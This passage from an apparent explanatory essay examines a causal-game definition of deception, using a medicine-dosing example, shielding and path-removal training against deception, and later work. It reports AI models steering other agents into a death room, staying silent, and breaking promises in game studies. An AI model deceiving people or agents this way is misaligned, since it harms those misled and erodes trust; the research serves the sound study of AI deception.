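| **Doesn't deceive him about the drink** | Ana offers the medicine openly | A woman who wants only his mother's approval offers it openly |

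Cora values Ben's recovery at −10 and shares his view of the medicine. To her, a hidden dose is worth −2 − 3 = −5, doing nothing is worth −6, and telling him is worth −6 − 3 = −9, so she hides the dose. Telling him would also be worth −5 if he were certain to drink. She therefore deceives him in the same way as Ana does, and only the test of intention distinguishes them.

A finding of no deception applies only to the propositions tested. The woman in the bottom right doesn't mislead Ben about what is in the cup. But he may think she is fond of him, and if he would refuse medicine from someone who didn't care, she could fake affection to get him to take it. She would then deceive him about her motives, much like the agent in Wu and colleagues' animations that only appeared to help.

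The bottom left includes helpers who are honestly mistaken. Suppose the medicine harms patients like Ben, but Ana tells him it will do him good. He believes her and takes it. She intentionally causes his decision and his belief is false, but she would have left the medicine in the cupboard if she had observed it was harmful. She therefore shares his belief, so the third condition for deception fails. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli's example is a tennis umpire who sees 99 per cent of balls correctly but makes an honest mistake about one.

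A helper may gain from another agent's false belief without having deceived that agent. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, describes Mary, whose phone shows the wrong day. John laughs at her for thinking it is Tuesday, so she shows him the phone and convinces him. Mary benefits because John stops mocking her, but she hasn't deceived him, because she also believes it is Tuesday.

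Accidental miscommunication is harder to exclude. In another of Ward, Toni and Belardinelli's examples, one submarine correctly signals the location of a minefield to another, but noise garbles the message. They say this isn't deception because the signaller didn't intend the false belief. But their first condition concerns the other agent's decision, not its belief. It excludes the submarine case, because the signaller didn't want the other to steer into the mines, but it doesn't exclude a misunderstanding that leads to the decision the speaker wanted.

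Suppose Ana tells Ben that there is medicine in the cup, expecting him to agree to drink it. He is half asleep, mishears her as saying there isn't any, and drinks. If we compare her policy with one of keeping the cup to herself, she intentionally causes him to drink. His belief is false and she doesn't share it, so she meets all three conditions for deception even though she told him the truth. Comparing her policy with an honest one avoids this result, because her policy is already honest.

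### Who decides what is false

In Sahbane and colleagues' games, everyone shares one model, which determines whether a belief is false. For Ana and Ben, we have to use the helper's own model to determine what she intends and the modeller's model to determine whether the recipient's belief is false. This distinction matters little when the belief is about what is in a cup, since anyone can have the tea analysed, but it matters more when the belief is about what the medicine does.

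Vera, from the previous section, wants Ben to stay ill and is wrongly certain that the medicine will keep him ill. Suppose she tells him that it will cure him. Ben has no prior view, so he believes her and takes it, though he would have refused if she had told him what she thinks. She intentionally causes his decision, because if he were certain to take the medicine anyway, she could tell him what she thinks and expect the same result. She doesn't believe what she tells him, because if she had observed that the medicine cures, she would have left it in the cupboard.

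A modeller who believes, as Vera does, that the medicine doesn't cure will judge that Ben's belief is false and that she deceives him. A pharmacologist who knows that it does cure will judge that his belief is true and that she doesn't deceive him, even though her words and wishes are the same in both models. Thormann would call the second case attempted deception, which seems the better description. If we want to know whether Ben can trust Vera, an attempt to deceive him matters as much as a successful deception.

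Ana believes what she tells Ben about the medicine's effects, so although she is mistaken, she isn't deceiving him about them, whoever builds the model. Sometimes the modeller can't judge whether Ana is deceiving Ben. If she gives him herbs and tells him that they will balance his humours, a model without humours contains nothing that could make his belief true or false.

Disagreement also affects who we think gains from a deception. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) studies games in which AI models make public promises that they can then break. It calls a lie "win-win" if the liar gains and the group doesn't lose, "selfish" if the liar gains at the group's expense, "altruistic" if the group gains and the liar doesn't, and "sabotaging" if neither gains. Suppose Ana promised Ben plain tea and broke the promise. Her lie is win-win if breaking the promise leaves both of them better off, as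 her figures show, but sabotaging if it leaves both worse off, as his show.

### Two ways to prevent deception

Sahbane and colleagues use the definition to compare two ways of training an agent not to deceive. In the first, they train the signaller in an altered game without the arrow from its decision to the opponent's, so it can't learn to choose actions for their effect on the opponent. In the war game, the only reward its action can then affect is the 1 it gets for doing what suits its type, so it learns the honest policy.

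The second method, called shielding, checks policies without changing the game. It starts from a reference policy known to be safe. When training produces a better policy, a program tests the three conditions for deception in every setting, using the reference policy as the alternative. If the new policy deceives in any setting, the program rejects it. Otherwise, the new policy becomes the reference. This method also finds the honest policy in the war game.

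The methods give different answers in a second game, where the signaller advises a player who is betting on a number. The number is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and only the signaller can see it. The signaller gains when the player bets correctly, but one time in ten it would gain more if the player bet on the next number up (or on 0 if the number is 2). Suppose a correct bet is worth 1 to the signaller and the wrong bet it sometimes prefers is worth 2. Always advising honestly then earns it 1, while lying whenever it prefers the wrong bet earns an average of 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. The player does best to follow the advice in either case, because even a signaller that sometimes lies is right nine times out of ten.

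With the path removed, the signaller can't affect its own payoff, so it learns nothing and the player has to guess. With these numbers, guessing gives the signaller a payoff of only 0.4. Checking policies removed the lies and kept the useful advice, so the signaller learned the best honest policy.

Helpers often need to influence the people they help. Suppose Ana knows Ben's figures and can also go through the leaflet with him before offering the medicine. This lowers her utility by 3 in total and persuades him three times in four, so it is worth 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 3 − 3 = 4.5 to her. That is less than she gets from hiding the dose, but more than she gets from doing nothing or making a bare offer. A policy check would rule out hiding the dose, so she would explain the leaflet instead. If we trained her as though nothing she did could affect whether Ben takes the medicine, she would see no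 point in explaining and would never choose to.

These are toy results from 2023. Each game has a single step and few enough possibilities to find the best policies by hand, and the other player's policy never changes. Sahbane and colleagues point out that checking every setting may be impossible in larger problems, that the method needs a safe policy to start from, and that nobody knows how reliably it finds good ones from there. The check covers only the propositions someone gives it, so a helper who was honest about the drink could still pass while lying about her motives.

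### How later work uses and disputes the definition

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) proposes four risk levels for research on deceptive AI, modelled on the biosafety levels for work with germs. Starace and colleagues use this definition to decide which research the scheme covers. They like that researchers can test it by changing a system's inputs, and that it covers deception through silence or true statements. It also separates deception from persuasion, in which the speaker acts as though the proposition is true.

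But when they restate the third condition for algorithms, they add that the algorithm's behaviour would differ if the proposition were true. The signaller in the war game defends whether it is strong or weak, and Ana hands over dosed tea and plain tea in the same way, so neither would still count as deceiving anyone. The original condition is better because it covers both cases.

Other researchers define deception without reference to intention. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define it as producing outputs that systematically induce or maintain false beliefs, and treat whether a goal lies behind those outputs as a separate, empirical question. *AI Deception* (2025) also avoids attributing intention, but requires that the false beliefs change what the receiver does in the signaller's favour. These definitions make sense for protecting users, because a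 false statement can hurt them whatever produced it, but they are too broad for judging helpers. For example, under Shi and colleagues' definition, a doctor who sincerely repeats a textbook error to every patient is deceiving them.

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) widens the definition differently, to cover leaving others uninformed. In its game, four AI agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth more to an agent that doesn't have to share it, and the fourth is a death room. Only one agent knows which room that is, and nobody tells it to deceive the others. Eight leading models played the informed agent and acted deceptively in 73 per cent of runs overall, ranging from 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 per cent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The two Claude models mostly proposed the death room to another agent, while Grok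 mostly stayed silent or endorsed a plan that put someone else there.

Casey and colleagues count an agent as deceptive if it neither shares information that others need nor uses it to help them. By this standard, a visitor who sees Ana dose the tea and says nothing because he thinks it is none of his business might be deceptive. Under the causal-game definition he isn't, since he doesn't keep quiet in order to get Ben to drink. Casey and colleagues also count an agent as honest if it steers others away from the death room without giving a reason. Ana is doing something similar for Ben by her own figures, but by his she is luring him into danger. Their standard makes helping part of honesty, so it can't be used to judge whether a well-meaning helper is also deceiving someone.

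Their variations on the game give some evidence about the agents' reasons. When the researchers told all four agents that one of them knew which room was the death room, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. When they told the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal, only one model's behaviour changed. The others' survival therefore seems to have had little influence on most of the models, although they may have treated the deaths as just part of a game.

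Some authors want stricter conditions. Thormann requires the deceiver to represent the proposition as false and to want the other to believe it, or at least not to find out the truth. Ana meets this requirement because she knows the medicine is there and wants Ben not to discover it. A salesman who tells Ben that some herbs will cure him, without knowing or caring whether they will, doesn't meet it. Under the causal-game definition, he deceives Ben if the herbs don't work. Thormann's version also excludes the case in which Ben mishears Ana. But applying it requires evidence about a system's internal states, and Thormann grants that the evidence from language models doesn't yet settle whether they have the required ones.

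Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, warns against inferring deception from misleading output. A program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information, and another to decide whether to admit it, will trade and deny it a quarter of the time. The causal-game definition already excludes this program, because the coins would fall the same way if the listener's response were guaranteed. Shkolnikov suggests checking whether a system prefers a falsehood specifically when the falsehood benefits it, as when denying a trade protects the gains from it. He also argues that deceptive behaviour doesn't show that a model devised the strategy, which may come from its instructions or training. The strategy's origin matters for explaining the behaviour, but it matters less for the person deceived. For example, a nurse who hides a dose on a doctor's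 orders still deceives the patient.

Any version that mentions the deceiver's beliefs is hard to apply to language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that what a model seems to believe changes easily with context, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. The behavioural test depends on what the system would have done if it had observed that $\phi$ was false. If we tell a model that the drink contains medicine and it changes its answer, it may have updated a belief about the drink or started playing a different character.
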